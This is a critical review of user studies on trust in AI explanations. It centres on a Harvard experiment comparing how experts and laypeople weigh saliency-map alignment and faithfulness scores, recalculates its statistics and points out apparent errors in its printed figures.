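Suppose a pneumothorax classifier responds to only two features, the lung edge and the chest drain. We make 20 copies of an X-ray and hide the edge in 4, the drain in another 4, and both in 2 more. We then fit a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs by least squares. This gives a simple model that starts at 0.21, then adds 0.13 if the edge is visible and 0.63 if the drain is visible.

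| Visible features | Copies | Classifier | Simple model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge and drain | 10 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Drain only | 4 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Edge only | 4 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 2 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

With a tolerance of 0.10, the two models agree on all but the last two copies, so the F-score is 18/20 = 0.90. With a tolerance of 0.05, they agree only on the first ten, so the F-score is 0.50. The explanation is the same at both tolerances. It gives the drain about five times the weight of the lung edge, so the map would highlight the drain.

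The score also depends on the neighbourhood. If we tested the same simple model on 20 copies, 10 of them with both features hidden, the F-score would be 0.50 even with the more generous tolerance. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* proves a general version of this, which it calls a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is always another where its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any simple model could achieve over all possible inputs. In the example, no weighted sum can come within 0.06 of the classifier on all four rows, because the edge and the drain together raise the score by less than the sum of what each adds alone.

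An F-score means little without its tolerance and neighbourhood. The F-scores in the experiment had neither, because Han and colleagues assigned them instead of calculating them. For some explanations, such as Grad-CAM maps, an F-score could not be calculated directly. Grad-CAM falls outside the framework, and its maps do not come with a simple model whose outputs could be compared with the classifier's.

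### Why real faithfulness is hard to measure

Deletion tests don't need a simple model, but they have other problems. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested saliency methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The researchers deleted parts of each scan in the order of importance given by the saliency map, 5% at a time, and recorded the network's confidence. If a map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so the area under the confidence curve should be small. As a baseline, they also deleted parts in random order.

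When the researchers painted the deleted parts black, random deletion scored 0.355. Grad-CAM was barely better at 0.347, and a variant called HiResCAM was slightly worse at 0.358. They then repeated the test, this time excluding the deleted parts from the network's computation. Random deletion scored 0.512, HiResCAM 0.417 and Grad-CAM 0.336, so both methods were clearly better than random deletion. The maps and the network were the same in both tests. The results probably differed because the black paint was darker than anything in the test scans and affected the network's output along with the missing tissue.

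The study also stresses that the ranking of methods changed with the type of deletion. This change means less for the top two, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, because their scores never differed by more than 0.01 in these tests and their margins of error overlapped. The comparison with random deletion is stronger evidence that the type of deletion matters, since a method can look useless or fairly good depending on the replacement used.

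Even a perfect deletion test would not resolve a more basic disagreement between measures of faithfulness. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analyse eight such measures and prove that some can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two that are easy to confuse are "comprehensiveness", which is how far the classifier's score falls when we remove the highlighted features, and "sufficiency", which is how well the score holds up when we keep only those features.

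Two tests of an explanation's faithfulness can conflict. One keeps only the feature that the explanation names, and the other removes it. Suppose a classifier uses the drain, the lung edge and the dark area beside the edge, and its score is 0.95 when all three are visible. The drain gives 0.60, with or without the dark area. The edge gives 0.30 alone and 0.90 with the dark area. One explanation names the drain and another names the edge. If we keep only the named feature, the drain does better (0.60 against 0.30). If we remove it, the edge does better, because the score falls to 0.60 without the edge but only to 0.90 without the drain.

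Neither test is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a highlighted region is ambiguous, since it could mean that the prediction depends on the region or that the region is enough to produce the prediction. They conclude that the choice of test must depend on the explanation's purpose. A hospital worried about shortcuts might care most about sufficiency, since it would want to know whether a drain could trigger an alarm without any sign of disease. A doctor asking what decided the prediction for one patient might prefer comprehensiveness.

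*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of explanation methods, cites evidence that several popular measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly with each other, and that the method that scores highest on one measure often scores lowest on another. It recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

A real auditor would therefore have several uncertain and possibly conflicting scores, whereas participants in the Harvard study had one number and no reason to doubt it. The study thus tests how people respond when someone tells them how faithful an explanation is. This makes it easier for faithfulness to influence trust, so if experts pay little attention to it here, they seem unlikely to pay more when the scores are uncertain or conflict.

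### Other explanations for the verdicts

A neutral name would have been better than "F-score", which in machine learning usually means the F1 score. F1 measures a classifier's accuracy by combining the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. The breast MRI network, for instance, had an F1 of 0.63 for malignant scans. Computer science students are likely to have seen the term used this way. The survey explained its own meaning, but a student who forgot the explanation could take 0.05 as a sign of a terrible classifier. The model's 97% accuracy might not correct her, because a model that misses nearly every case of a rare disease can have both scores. If she then rejected the model, she would seem to be responding to its faithfulness when she was responding to its accuracy.

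Another difficulty is that the study showed faithfulness as a number and alignment as a picture. Anyone can see that 0.95 is higher than 0.05, but only someone who knows the task can tell whether a map highlights the right area. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes an experiment in which an AI agent explained its actions in words or in bare numbers. People with and without a background in AI both had unwarranted faith in the numbers. Those with a background associated the numbers with logical thinking, and some of the others took being unable to understand them as a sign of the agent's intelligence. The comparison is loose because those numbers were the explanation, while the F-score rates one. Still, the experiment suggests that some of the F-score's influence could come from its being a number.

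It is also hard to say which property matters more, because the study showed faithfulness as a score and alignment as a map. There is no common scale for comparing the difference between 0.05 and 0.95 with the difference between a good map and a bad one, and a fainter map or a less extreme score could change their relative effects. An experimenter could present both properties as numbers, for example by adding an overlap score for alignment, or show faithfulness visually by covering the highlighted region and letting participants see whether the prediction changes.

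The stated accuracy was also a number, but it never varied, and people tend to stop noticing a figure that is the same on every screen. With only one level of accuracy, the study cannot show whether alignment would matter more or less for a model that was 70% accurate. Participants saw only one image per model, so they could not observe the accuracy themselves, and people may weigh accuracy differently when they have experienced it. Keeping accuracy constant rules it out as a cause of differences between the conditions, but it also prevents the study from comparing the influence of accuracy with that of explanations.

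### One image per cell

A more serious problem is that each cell had only one image in each task, and Han and colleagues do not mention randomizing the order of the images or rotating them among the cells. If everyone saw one X-ray in cell A and a different one in cell B, the difference between the two verdicts could come partly from the X-rays. Perhaps one showed an obvious pneumothorax and the other a subtle one, and participants found it easier to believe that a model could handle the obvious case. The order could also have affected the verdicts if cell A always came first.

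Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) describes conflicting studies on whether jurors believe child witnesses less than adults. Researchers had typically filmed one child and one adult giving the same scripted testimony. When Wells and two colleagues filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups. The earlier studies had tested only whether one particular child was more credible than one particular adult, and recruiting more jurors would not have fixed that.

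Wells and Windschitl point out that the problem disappears when the same stimulus occurs in every condition. The Harvard study could easily have done this, since its maps and scores were invented. Four versions of the survey could have rotated the images, so that each image appeared in each condition for about a quarter of the participants. A and C differ only in the F-score, so they could have used the same drawn map.

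The design offers some protection against chance differences between the images. It includes three tasks, and the images are unlikely to have favoured the same cells in all of them. Comparisons between groups are also safer than comparisons between cells, because the doctors and students saw the same images. An odd X-ray could distort a comparison between groups only if it had different effects on people who can read X-rays and people who cannot.

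A few more images per cell would also have helped. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that five to ten stimuli can be enough if researchers choose them carefully to rule out other causes and then examine the result for each one. He reanalyses a study of when people think it acceptable to reveal someone's secret. Whether the secret act was intentional had a clear effect on average across 20 pairs of scenarios, but nearly half of the pairs did not show it. Researchers cannot make this check within a task that has only one image per cell.

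### No verdict without an explanation

Every participant saw an explanation for every model, so the study did not measure what people thought of a 97% accurate model without one. Suppose a group's average verdict is +1 in cell A and -1 in cell B. The good explanation in A may have raised trust, the bad one in B may have lowered it, or both. The neutral score of 0 is not necessarily the baseline, because people who hear that a model is 97% accurate might start at +1. In that case, the aligned and faithful explanation in A would have added no trust, and the whole difference would come from trust lost in B.

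A hospital deciding whether to display explanations would need this baseline. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a study of systems that answer questions about images, obtained one by presenting each of ten questions in three stages. Participants saw only the model's answer, then an explanation the model had written, then scores for the explanation's quality. After each stage they said whether they believed the answer. A study of the four cells could use the same sequence, asking for a verdict after the accuracy figure, another after the map and a third after the F-score. The third verdict would be especially useful in cell B, where a careful expert who has already seen the map highlight the wrong region should lower her verdict again when she learns that the map is faithful.

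## What the Harvard study found, and how far its numbers support it

Han and colleagues subtracted each participant's verdict in one cell from their verdict in another, then averaged the differences over the group. A difference of 1 is one step on the five-point scale.

| Group and task | People | Alignment, high F-score (A − B) | Alignment, low F-score (C − D) | F-score, aligned map (A − C) | F-score, unaligned map (B − D) |
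|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | | | | | |
| Students, butterfly sexes | 22 | **1.50** | **1.05** | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students, butterfly species | 19 | **1.63** | **1.47** | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Doctors, butterfly species | 20 | **1.25** | **0.95** | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Doctors, X-rays | 17 | **1.81** | **1.11** | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| **Laypeople** | | | | | |
| Doctors, butterfly sexes | 20 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | **0.80** |
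| Students, X-rays | 18 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Bold figures are statistically significant. Han and colleagues tested each average by dividing it by its standard error, which is roughly how much the average would vary if they repeated the study with new people. The further the result, called t, is from zero, the smaller the p-value, which is the probability of an average at least this far from zero if the true average were zero. They ran 36 tests, the 24 in the table and 12 that compare groups. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about two of the 36 would come out significant by chance, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

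Alignment moved the experts' verdicts by between 0.95 and 1.81 steps, and all eight results met the significance threshold. A high F-score raised the laypeople's verdicts by 0.45 and 0.80 steps on butterflies and by 0.32 and 0.09 steps on X-rays, but only the 0.80-step increase met the threshold. None of the F-score's effects on the experts' verdicts met it. The largest was 0.82 steps, for doctors on X-rays, with a p-value of 0.0026.

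These figures are all differences, and the paper's tables do not give the average verdict in each cell. A one-step gap could therefore mean a shift from neutral to a mild recommendation, or from outright rejection to mild rejection.

### Experts and laypeople cell by cell

The other 12 tests compare experts' and laypeople's average verdicts in the same cell. Han and colleagues predicted that experts would be more favourable in cells A and C, where the map is aligned, and less favourable in B and D.

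| Cell | Butterfly sexes, experts minus laypeople | X-rays, experts minus laypeople | Butterfly species, doctors minus students |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.95** | **0.90** | −0.13 |
| B | −0.65 | −0.81 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.91 | −0.33 |
| D | −0.25 | **−0.55** | 0.33 |

All eight differences between experts and laypeople are in the predicted direction, although only three are significant. This is good evidence that experts respond more to alignment, but it doesn't show whether laypeople use the F-score. If laypeople had judged every model the same, experts would still have been above them in A and C and below them in B and D.

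Doctors and students were both experts on butterfly species, and the differences between the two groups there are generally smaller, with none significant. But one of these differences is 0.47, not much smaller than the 0.55 that is significant on X-rays, so this comparison cannot show that doctors and students with the same knowledge judge alike.

### What the participants wrote

When asked how they had decided, students tended to mention the F-score and doctors the heatmap. One student used the F-score for the lungs because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct". One doctor found the heatmap "more important than any F value stats", and another considered "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy".

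A saliency map shows which areas the model relied on only if the map is faithful. The doctor who gave the last answer seems to have assumed the maps were faithful, even though half of them came with a score indicating they were not. A different student wanted explanations that "matched the background knowledge I was given and had high F-scores". Someone who followed this sensible rule would recommend only the model in cell A. Han and colleagues quote these answers as examples and do not count how many people gave each kind, so the quotations suggest how people reasoned but do not show how common the reasoning was.

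Participants also said whether they would prefer, in medicine, an accurate model that is harder to interpret or an interpretable one that is less accurate. The 22 students split almost evenly, with 7 for accuracy, 8 for interpretability and 7 for "it depends". Of the 21 doctors who answered, 6 chose accuracy, 3 chose interpretability and 12 said it depends. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Doctors who said it depends explained that accuracy matters more in some clinical situations, especially where medical knowledge is limited. They also wanted to see how confident the model was in its prediction, which the experiment did not show them.

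### The authors' conclusion

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, while domain experts base theirs on alignment. The researchers suggest that strong prior knowledge biases experts toward judging an explanation by whether it matches what they know, without first checking that it is faithful. Laypeople lack this knowledge, so they can rely only on faithfulness. The paper recommends teaching users to interpret explanations properly and developing simple measures of faithfulness for them.

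Han and colleagues are more cautious when presenting their results than in the abstract. They write that trust "tends to be associated" with one property or the other, and they acknowledge that not all the results for lay participants are significant, a qualification the abstract omits.

### Errors in the printed figures

Some of the paper's figures cannot be right. The corrections here are recalculations from its tables.

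Han and colleagues give their significance threshold as 0.05/36 = 0.0001, but 0.05/36 is 0.0014. Six of the twelve results they report as significant would not be significant at 0.0001: the only significant lay result, three of the four expert results for C minus D, and two of the group comparisons. All twelve pass at 0.0014, and no other result does, so they must have applied the correct threshold and misprinted it.

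The doctors' results contain a more serious error. Their t values for A minus B and C minus D are 5.78 and 4.5 for both butterfly species and X-rays, although the averages differ. The paper gives X-ray p-values of 0.000014 and 0.00025, which fit the 20 doctors in the butterfly task. With the 17 doctors in the X-ray analysis, these t values would give 0.000028 and 0.00036. Someone probably copied the butterfly t values and p-values into the X-ray column.

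The true t values for X-rays are therefore unknown, but we can calculate how much the doctors' answers could vary before the results stopped being significant. The standard deviation measures how far individuals typically are from their group's average. With 17 doctors, an average of 1.81 passes the corrected threshold if the standard deviation is below about 1.9 steps, and an average of 1.11 passes if it is below about 1.2. In the other three expert groups, the standard deviation for these comparisons was between 0.7 and 1.1, so the first result is almost certainly significant and the second probably is, though only narrowly.

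The number of students in the lay X-ray group is also doubtful. A group's total must be a whole number of steps, so a group of a given size can have only certain averages. Eighteen students could average 0.22 or 0.28, but not 0.23. All the averages for this group fit 22 students, as if nobody had been excluded. This makes the rule for selecting laypeople even less clear.

Finally, the comparisons between groups in each cell are inconsistent with the differences within groups. On X-rays, doctors were more favourable than students by 0.90 in cell A and 0.91 in cell C. The gap between A and C should therefore be almost the same for both groups, but it is 0.82 for doctors and 0.32 for students. The two analyses may have included different people, which could explain some of the inconsistencies. But that can't explain cell D of the butterfly-sex task, where the paper reports a difference of 0.25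 with a t of 0.14. On a scale from -2 to +2 with groups of this size, a difference of 0.25 would give a t of at least about 0.39, even if answers were as divided as possible.

The differences within groups are more dependable. Subtracting C − D from A − B must give the same result as subtracting B − D from A − C, because both calculations use the same four verdicts. The two results match to within rounding in all six groups.

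Han and colleagues do not seem to have posted a corrected version. They posted the latest version on 12 December 2023, three days after the first. Its header names that year's Machine Learning for Health symposium, but the paper is not in the proceedings, *Machine Learning for Health (ML4H)*, edited by Hegselmann, Parziale and colleagues (2023). It is also not among the peer-reviewed articles on the CV of its senior author, Lakkaraju.

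### Do laypeople follow the F-score?

The claim about laypeople rests on one significant result out of four, which came from doctors acting as the laypeople in the butterfly-sex task. Han and colleagues write that the X-ray task reproduced the butterfly results. It did reproduce the experts' response to alignment and the laypeople's lack of one, but the laypeople's response to faithfulness was much weaker on X-rays.

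The study was too small to tell a weak response from none. The students' B minus D on X-rays averaged 0.09 with a t of 0.42, which is enough to recover the spread of their answers:

standard error = 0.09 / 0.42 ≈ 0.21

standard deviation = 0.21 × √18 ≈ 0.9

With 18 students, t has to reach about 3.8 to pass the corrected threshold, so their average had to be at least 0.8 steps. A true effect of 0.8 steps would pass only about half the time, because the average in any one sample can fall on either side of the true effect. A true effect of half a step would pass about 12% of the time, and one of about a full step would pass 80% of the time. If the group really had 22 students, the standard deviation would be about 1.0, and an 80% chance of passing would still require a true effect of about one step.

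So the students may well have given the F-score some weight. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about -0.1 to 0.8 for A minus C and from about -0.4 to 0.5 for B minus D. The two lay groups may not differ, since the gap between 0.80 for the doctors and 0.09 for the students has a p-value of about 0.02, well short of the paper's own standard for significance.

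This lack of sensitivity also affects the expert results. Han and colleagues predicted no effect in half of their 24 within-group comparisons, including every expert response to the F-score. A strict threshold makes those predictions easier to satisfy because it makes any effect harder to detect. The experiment usually misses effects of half a step, so it can't confirm that experts ignore faithfulness.

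The paper also does not test whether laypeople respond to faithfulness more than experts do. To say that different factors matter to the two groups, it is not enough to find a significant effect in one and not in the other, since the effects themselves may be nearly the same size. The averages allow four direct comparisons:

| Task and map | Laypeople's response to F-score | Experts' response to F-score |
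|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sexes, aligned map | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Butterfly sexes, unaligned map | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| X-rays, aligned map | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| X-rays, unaligned map | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Laypeople responded more than experts in only one of the four comparisons. The p-value for that difference, recalculated from the printed averages and t values, is about 0.004, which would not pass the corrected threshold. On X-rays, the task closest to medical practice, the F-score influenced the doctors at least as much as the students, so the study does not support the idea that laypeople attend to faithfulness more than experts do on that task.

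The study better supports a narrower claim, that doctors who had not learned to tell male butterflies from female ones preferred models with high F-scores. Both of their differences were positive and averaged 0.63 steps. The paper reports no test of this average, but its t-statistic must be at least 3.5 however the two differences were related, which gives a p-value of about 0.002 or less.

Most of the doctors who were laypeople on butterfly sexes were experts on butterfly species and X-rays. When the map was unaligned, a high F-score raised their verdict by 0.80 steps on butterfly sexes, where they could not tell the map was wrong. It had no effect on butterfly species and raised their verdict by 0.11 steps on X-rays, where they could tell. This fits the study's theory that knowing the task makes people pay less attention to the score. But when the map was aligned, a high score raised the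 doctors' verdict by 0.45 steps when they were laypeople and by 0.30 and 0.82 steps when they were experts, so knowledge did not have that effect there. The students barely responded to the score on unaligned maps, whether or not they knew the task.

The students may have paid the score so little attention on X-rays because they were reluctant to recommend or reject a medical model that they could not judge, or because they thought that 97% accuracy mattered more. They may even have reasoned well, since in the worked example a layperson who cannot read the map has no reason to change his estimate of the model because of its F-score.

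### Do experts care only about alignment?

The experts' response to alignment is the study's strongest result. It appeared both in students who judged butterflies after a short lesson and in doctors who judged X-rays. A direct comparison of experts and laypeople also supports it. On the butterfly-sex task, alignment at a high F-score moved the experts 1.60 steps more than the laypeople, with a recalculated t of about 6.6.

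The lay results also help address the problem of having only one image per cell. Laypeople could not tell whether a map was aligned, so any preference for A over B or C over D probably came from the images themselves, their order or chance. These differences were -0.10, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.00. The choice of images is therefore unlikely to explain the experts' gaps of one to nearly two steps, unless the images had features only an expert would notice. It could explain a larger share of the responses to the F-score, most of which were below half a step.

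It is harder to decide whether the experts were reasoning badly. The ideal judge in the worked example responds strongly to alignment when the F-score is high and hardly at all when the F-score is low. The difference between those two responses is the interaction, (A − B) − (C − D).

| Expert group | Interaction, in steps | C − D as a share of A − B |
|---|---|---|
| Students, butterfly sexes | 0.45 | 70% |
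| Students, butterfly species | 0.16 | 90% |
| Doctors, butterfly species | 0.30 | 76% |
| Doctors, X-rays | 0.70 | 61% |

All four interactions have the right sign, so the experts seem to have discounted the unfaithful maps a little, but not nearly enough. Between 61% and 90% of the effect of alignment remained when the score was about 0.05, whereas the ideal judge keeps about 3%. This comparison is rough because verdicts and probabilities are different scales, but no rescaling would make the two patterns look alike.

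The experts preferred C to D by about one step or more in every group. A high bar wouldn't justify this, because an expert who approved only the model in cell A, as the regulator does, would give C and D the same verdict. An expert who thinks an aligned map is unlikely to be an accident may reasonably doubt the low score, which would justify some preference for C. But that doubt would be a large departure from what participants learned about the score, and none of the quoted answers mentions it.

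The experts also rated the model about the same whether a map of the wrong region was faithful (B) or unfaithful (D). The ideal judge rates B well below D, but B minus D was 0.05, -0.11, 0.00 and 0.11 for the four expert groups. The printed figures allow a confidence interval for three of the groups, and in each the interval excludes B being more than about 0.4 steps below D. The experts seem to have marked the model down by the same amount for a map in the wrong place, whatever the map's faithfulness score.

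This could happen if they had already given D the lowest verdict and could not go lower. Some may have done so, but that cannot be the whole explanation. On X-rays, the doctors' average verdict in D was about 1.9 steps below their average in A. If every doctor had given D the lowest verdict, the average in A would have been slightly below neutral, which would be strange for a model with 97% accuracy and an explanation that was both faithful and aligned. If the average in A was a mild recommendation, the average in D was about -0.9, and the average in B could still have been more than a full step lower.

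Experts did pay some attention to faithfulness when the map was aligned. A high F-score raised the verdict in all four groups. The doctors' verdict on X-rays rose by 0.82 steps, slightly more than the 0.80 in the only significant lay result. The doctors' result narrowly missed the corrected threshold because there were only 17 of them. Twenty doctors with the same average and spread would have produced a p-value of about 0.001, which would have passed. The difference in significance is therefore weak grounds for concluding that laypeople rely on faithfulness and experts do not.

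Han and colleagues do not test the interaction, and readers cannot test it from the printed figures alone. For the doctors on X-rays, the t value could be anywhere from about 1.9 to about 8, depending on whether the doctors with a large A minus C also had a large B minus D. A value of 1.9 would not be significant even at the ordinary 0.05 threshold, while a value of 8 would make the result one of the clearest in the study. Han and colleagues could calculate the t value from the participants' answers.

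The case for calling the experts biased therefore depends mainly on C minus D. Preferring an almost certainly unfaithful map by about one step is a real mistake if the experts understood the score. The paper does not report checking whether they did, and the doctor who wrote of "F value stats" may have meant the F value that medical papers report when they compare several groups. The doctors must have understood that a high score was better than a low one, because they used it to judge the butterfly models, whose maps they could not assess. But someone could know that much without realizing that a score of 0.05 is a reason to disregard the map. If that was the difficulty, a clearer explanation of the score might correct it, whereas a bias that comes from expertise itself would probably persist.

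## Experiments that varied the explanation and the accuracy together

Participants in the Harvard study read that every model was 97% accurate, but they could not check this. Someone who works with a classifier sees it succeed and fail, and may trust that experience more than a stated accuracy. In other studies, people watched a classifier handle a series of cases, with different explanations or none.

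### Being told the accuracy and seeing it

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied accuracy alone, without explanations. In their first experiment, 1,994 people recruited online read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. Some people were told in the instructions that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others were given no figure. All four figures were true, because the researchers had trained four models that had those accuracies on the earlier data but made identical predictions about the 40 dates. Halfway through, everyone learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80%.

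People who read a higher stated accuracy for the model followed it more often and reported more trust in it. The effect shrank after the feedback but did not disappear. In a second experiment, the stated accuracy still mattered when the model had been right every time, but hardly at all when it had been right only 55% of the time. In a third experiment, observed accuracy affected trust whatever stated accuracy people had read. People seemed to compare the model's performance with their own. They trusted it more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

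The 97% figure therefore probably influenced the Harvard participants, who had no experience with the models to compare it with. Some of those doctors also wanted to know how confident the model was in each prediction. Knowing this might have made less difference than they expected, since Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that stated and observed accuracy generally affect trust more than the model's confidence does.

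People can learn from experience only if they can tell when the model is wrong. Yin and colleagues gave their participants feedback, but patients using a medical app may never get any. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 British adults to judge 15 predictions about skin lesions without telling them the correct diagnoses. Each screen showed a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. The researchers varied what participants read beforehand about the model and its limitations, and which of five sets of cases they saw. The model was more accurate on some sets than on others.

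The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in how much people trusted the predictions, and the introduction explained another 5.4%. Ventura and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how close a person's trust is to the model's actual performance. The cases explained 31% of the variation in calibration on average, and the introduction added 3%. They conclude that participants seem to have noticed differences in the quality of the predictions.

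That does not follow, because the cases would explain much of this variation even if nobody had noticed anything. If everyone rated their trust at 70% whatever they saw, they would be 20 points off after a set in which the model was right 90% of the time and 10 points off after a set in which it was right 60% of the time. The 6.4% is better evidence, but the melanoma and reliability scores on the screen could have produced it. Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases. Laypeople seem to have learned little about the model's accuracy from predictions they could not check.

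### Faithful words and random words

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied a classifier's accuracy and its explanations. Participants imagined managing the social media account of a company that sells to teenagers, and sorted tweets into offensive and not offensive. Anyone fluent in English can usually do this, so participants could check the classifier's answers themselves and were domain experts in the sense used here. Each person first sorted 15 tweets alone. They then saw the same 15 tweets, described to them as "very similar" ones, along with the classifier's answers. The analysis included 286 people.

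The researchers used three classifiers. The first was a neural network with an accuracy of 97%. The second was a simpler model that adds up a weight for each word. The researchers changed every positive weight to 1 and every negative weight to -1, which brought its accuracy to 76%. The third was another neural network, trained with the two labels swapped, so it was right only 3% of the time. Each participant saw one classifier, with highlighting on the four words that had most influenced its answer, on four random words, or on no words.

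To check faithfulness, Papenmeier and colleagues gave each classifier only the four highlighted words from each tweet and recorded how often its answer stayed the same. The answer stayed the same for 97% to 100% of tweets with the influential words and for 72% to 77% with the random ones. Guessing would give about 50%, so the random words were still somewhat informative, and the two kinds of explanation differed much less in faithfulness than those in the Harvard study, which had F-scores of 0.95 and 0.05.

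Participants then filled in a trust questionnaire with 19 items, each scored from 1 to 5. These are the average scores:

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more for trust than explanations do. People trusted every version of a more accurate classifier at least as much as every version of a less accurate one. The row averages are 2.8, 2.5 and 2.0.

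Much of this difference comes from the classifier that was almost always wrong, which nobody would use. The other two differ in accuracy by 21 percentage points, and without explanations, trust was 0.4 points lower for the less accurate one. Replacing the faithful words in an explanation with random ones also lowered trust by 0.4 points when the classifier was 76% accurate. Within the range of accuracy that a buyer might consider, a bad explanation could therefore lower trust as much as a large drop in accuracy.

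Random words did no such damage when the classifier was 97% accurate, although both kinds of explanation led to less trust than no explanation. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to how a classifier behaves when they see it make three or four mistakes in 15 tweets. The effect of explanations would then depend on accuracy, but the evidence for this interaction is modest. If the nine groups were about equal in size, each had 32 people, and the rounded averages give a p-value of about 0.02 for the interaction. The study also divided its significance threshold by 9, the number of groups, although nine groups can be compared in 36 pairs.

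### Why random words cannot isolate faithfulness

Papenmeier and colleagues describe the contrast between influential and random words as a difference in fidelity, but the words also differ in alignment. Most people would explain why a tweet is offensive by pointing to the insult, and an accurate classifier probably relies on much the same words. Four random words might include "the" and a user name. The faithful explanations were therefore close to cell A (faithful and aligned) and the random ones to cell D (neither).

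If the Harvard experiment had included only A and D, it would have found that both students and doctors preferred A, but it could not have shown why. Students who had learned to tell male butterflies from female ones rated A 1.55 steps above D, and alignment could account for nearly all of that difference. Doctors who had not learned this rated A 0.70 steps above D, and the F-score was responsible for that difference.

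In the tweet study, alignment is the more likely cause. Nobody told participants how faithful the highlights were, so they could judge only whether the words made sense. Over 15 tweets, they might have noticed that the highlighted words had little to do with the classifier's answers, but they were probably too busy sorting tweets.

The researchers did not compare the faithful words with the words people would have chosen, so these may not have been perfectly aligned either. They suggest that even faithful words can disappoint users, because a network relies on statistical associations and people expect something more like human reasoning. This might explain why people trusted the 97% accurate classifier more when it gave no explanation.

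For the classifier trained on swapped labels, the faithful explanations probably highlighted the same insults, but as reasons to call the tweet harmless. Trust was about 2 with or without explanations, so Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations cannot trick people into trusting a bad classifier. This holds for a classifier that is obviously wrong about nearly every tweet, but it is little evidence about a pneumothorax classifier that does well on most patients and misses the untreated ones.

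Papenmeier and colleagues recommend testing whether people also accept explanations that look meaningful but are not faithful. Their study did not include such explanations, which belong in cell C.

### Boxes on the wrong part of the picture

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) varied alignment and accuracy but did not specify how faithful the explanations were. Sixty students looked at 40 pictures of cats and dogs, with answers from an imaginary classifier that was right about either 38 of them (95%) or 28 (70%). Some students saw no explanation, while others saw red boxes over either distinctive features, such as ears, snouts and paws, or the background and nondescript patches of fur. The researchers drew the boxes by hand, asked 14 people to rate them, and revised or dropped any that weren't clearly good or bad as intended.

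They then measured how accurate the students thought the classifier was. They showed the students 50 new pictures without answers, asked whether the classifier would get each one right, and then asked them to estimate its accuracy as a percentage.

Students who had seen the unaligned boxes expected more mistakes on the new pictures than either of the other groups did. Their direct estimates were also lower, although only the difference from the group without explanations was significant. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on whether the classifier was 95% or 70% accurate, but with ten students in each of the six groups, they could easily have missed such a dependence.

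Aligned boxes did not raise perceived accuracy above the level without explanations. Perceived accuracy had little room to rise when the classifier was 95% accurate. It had plenty of room at 70%, but students who saw no explanations already tended to overestimate the classifier's accuracy. The study had 20 students for each kind of explanation, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result is consistent with the tweet study, in which none of the explanations increased reported trust at any level of accuracy.

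Surprisingly, the unaligned boxes had an effect even though the students could see whether each answer was right. Their pessimism about the new pictures may have been sensible, since a classifier that recognises dogs by the grass behind them could fail on a dog indoors. Their low estimates of the accuracy they had just observed are harder to justify.

The result also helps to interpret the Harvard study. If badly placed boxes lower people's expectations even after they have watched 40 answers, one sentence saying that a model is 97% accurate probably would not prevent this. The experts who marked models down for unaligned maps may have done so largely because they expected those models to make more mistakes. In the skin-lesion study, ratings of trust in a prediction were closely related to estimates of its accuracy, with a correlation of 0.87.

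Nourani and colleagues made up the classifier, so the unaligned boxes could belong to cell B or cell D. Students who were told nothing about faithfulness probably assumed the boxes were faithful. If so, they were right to lose confidence. The Harvard experts, by contrast, were shown a low F-score as a warning in cell D.

### Plausible explanations with nothing behind them

Two small studies come closer to testing faithfulness separately. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) use "bogus explanations" to mean plausible explanations with no connection to the model, as in cell C. They gave 80 people ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries that had each finished first or last. Participants read the lyrics, heard a 20-second clip and guessed the result, then saw an AI's guesses and could change their own.

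The researchers used an imaginary AI, set its accuracy at 50%, and made it contradict about half of each person's answers. Forty participants also saw an explanation for each prediction. The researchers produced each explanation by picking a random line from the song and asking ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most.

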